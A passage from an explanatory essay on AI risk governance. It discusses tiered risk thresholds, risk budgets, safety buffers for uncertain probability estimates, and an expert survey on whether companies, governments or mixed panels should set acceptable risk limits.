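Also in June 2025, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), which presents the results of a meeting of experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. *Risk Tiers* proposes sorting AI systems into tiers by expected harm, with safeguards agreed in advance for each tier. The tiers would be based on numerical estimates of probability and severity where the evidence allows, on detailed scenarios where the uncertainty is too large, and on capability thresholds only as a last resort. The EU's Code of Practice also requires tiers, but lets companies base them on capability alone.

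Caputo and colleagues consider cyberattacks a good place to start using numbers, because small incidents will probably come before large ones and organisations already report many of them. (SaferAI has since published its estimates of yearly losses.) They also suggest a risk budget, which would let a company choose any safeguards that brought the risk down to an acceptable level. A company that had to cut its risk by three-quarters could use one safeguard that did so or two that each halved the remaining risk, whichever was cheaper.

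This plan's weakness is that it would produce numbers first for the best-understood dangers. Caputo and colleagues say the severity of losing control of AI is hard to estimate because the possible outcomes vary so much. That variation is also why an estimate would be so useful. A loss-of-control scenario with a rough probability would preserve more information than the scenario alone. Stelling and colleagues treat this combination as one acceptable way to state risk tolerance.

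Later papers describe slow progress. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that emerging safety practices for frontier AI often don't fit established risk management and may undermine it. It lists the unsolved problems and deliberately proposes no specific solutions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (workshop paper, September 2026) describes existing thresholds as still largely qualitative or based on capability. It argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify the right concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently.

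### Whether the probabilities are only guesses

The extended British line would allow an accident that kills a million people to happen once in 100 million years. Nobody could check such a figure for AI from experience. Nuclear engineers also work with very low probabilities, but they can often calculate them from records of how often pumps, valves and other parts fail. AI developers have to ask experts for estimates, and for misuse the probability depends on how many people want to cause a disaster.

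Many experts raised the same objection to risk estimates for nuclear power, which they thought were too uncertain and too hard for the public to understand. HSE replied that people should have an accurate account of industrial risks and how companies control them. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but it doesn't make them accurate enough to use in deciding whether a company may release a model.

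Since companies accept some risk with every release anyway, Koessler and colleagues would rather improve the estimates, for example by collecting data on near misses and small-scale harm. They add that companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments know more about potential attackers. In the epidemic example, a company could estimate the uplift but would need a government's help estimating the number of attempts.

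Caputo and colleagues propose handling the remaining uncertainty with safety buffers, which would be larger where measurement is worse or the possible harm is greater. If an estimate could be ten times too low, a company with a limit of 100 expected deaths would have to act at an estimate of 10, and the lower capability threshold in the example would fall from 0.8 points to 0.08. Buffers protect against errors of a known size, so they help less with a heavy tail, where experts may misjudge how large their errors could be.

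Because the estimates are uncertain, companies could also choose ones that suit them. A company that assumed an attempt every 200 years instead of every 20 would raise its lower capability threshold tenfold, to 8 points, without changing its model. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators verify the estimates, or require separate assessors for each stage of an attack so that nobody can easily aim for a desired total.

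These problems justify the cautious role that Koessler and colleagues give risk thresholds for now. An estimate that may be wrong by a factor of ten can't determine whether a model is just above or below a limit, but it can still show that one danger deserves far more protection than another if their expected harms differ by a factor of a thousand.

### Who should set the limit

Koessler and colleagues think regulators should set the acceptable level of risk, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company. Caputo and colleagues agree that governments and public deliberation should settle the question, and warn that competition gives companies a reason to cut corners. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, accepts that the decision requires public debate and input from many groups, although its members currently set their own thresholds.

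Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in autumn 2024 about who should set thresholds. Respondents rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They firmly rejected letting companies set thresholds alone (−1.43) and mildly rejected leaving it to governments alone (−0.42). They preferred panels that include both, along with academics, civil society and the people affected (1.08). Some respondents doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge to contribute much.

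The experts agreed that risk thresholds should inform decisions about releasing models (1.22). They also agreed that companies might play down risks to stay below a threshold (1.44) and that reliable ways of estimating risk were lacking (1.23). The average answer was exactly 0 on whether exceeding a risk threshold should automatically prevent a release. Respondents from outside the private sector tended to support basing capability thresholds on risk thresholds (0.70), while those from the private sector were close to neutral (−0.08).

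The survey can't show that experts favour thresholds over other kinds of rule, because it had no question comparing them. Many respondents also came from a network that advises the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, so they may not represent experts in general.

The public's limited knowledge is a weaker objection to letting it choose a limit than to letting it estimate the risk. At Canvey Island, specialists estimated the risk, but ministers decided whether people should have to live with it. Technical expertise hasn't led regulators to agree on a limit. According to a review that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly frequency for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion across industries and countries. In the epidemic example, if two regulators' limits differed by that much, one capability threshold would be 100,000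 times higher than the other.
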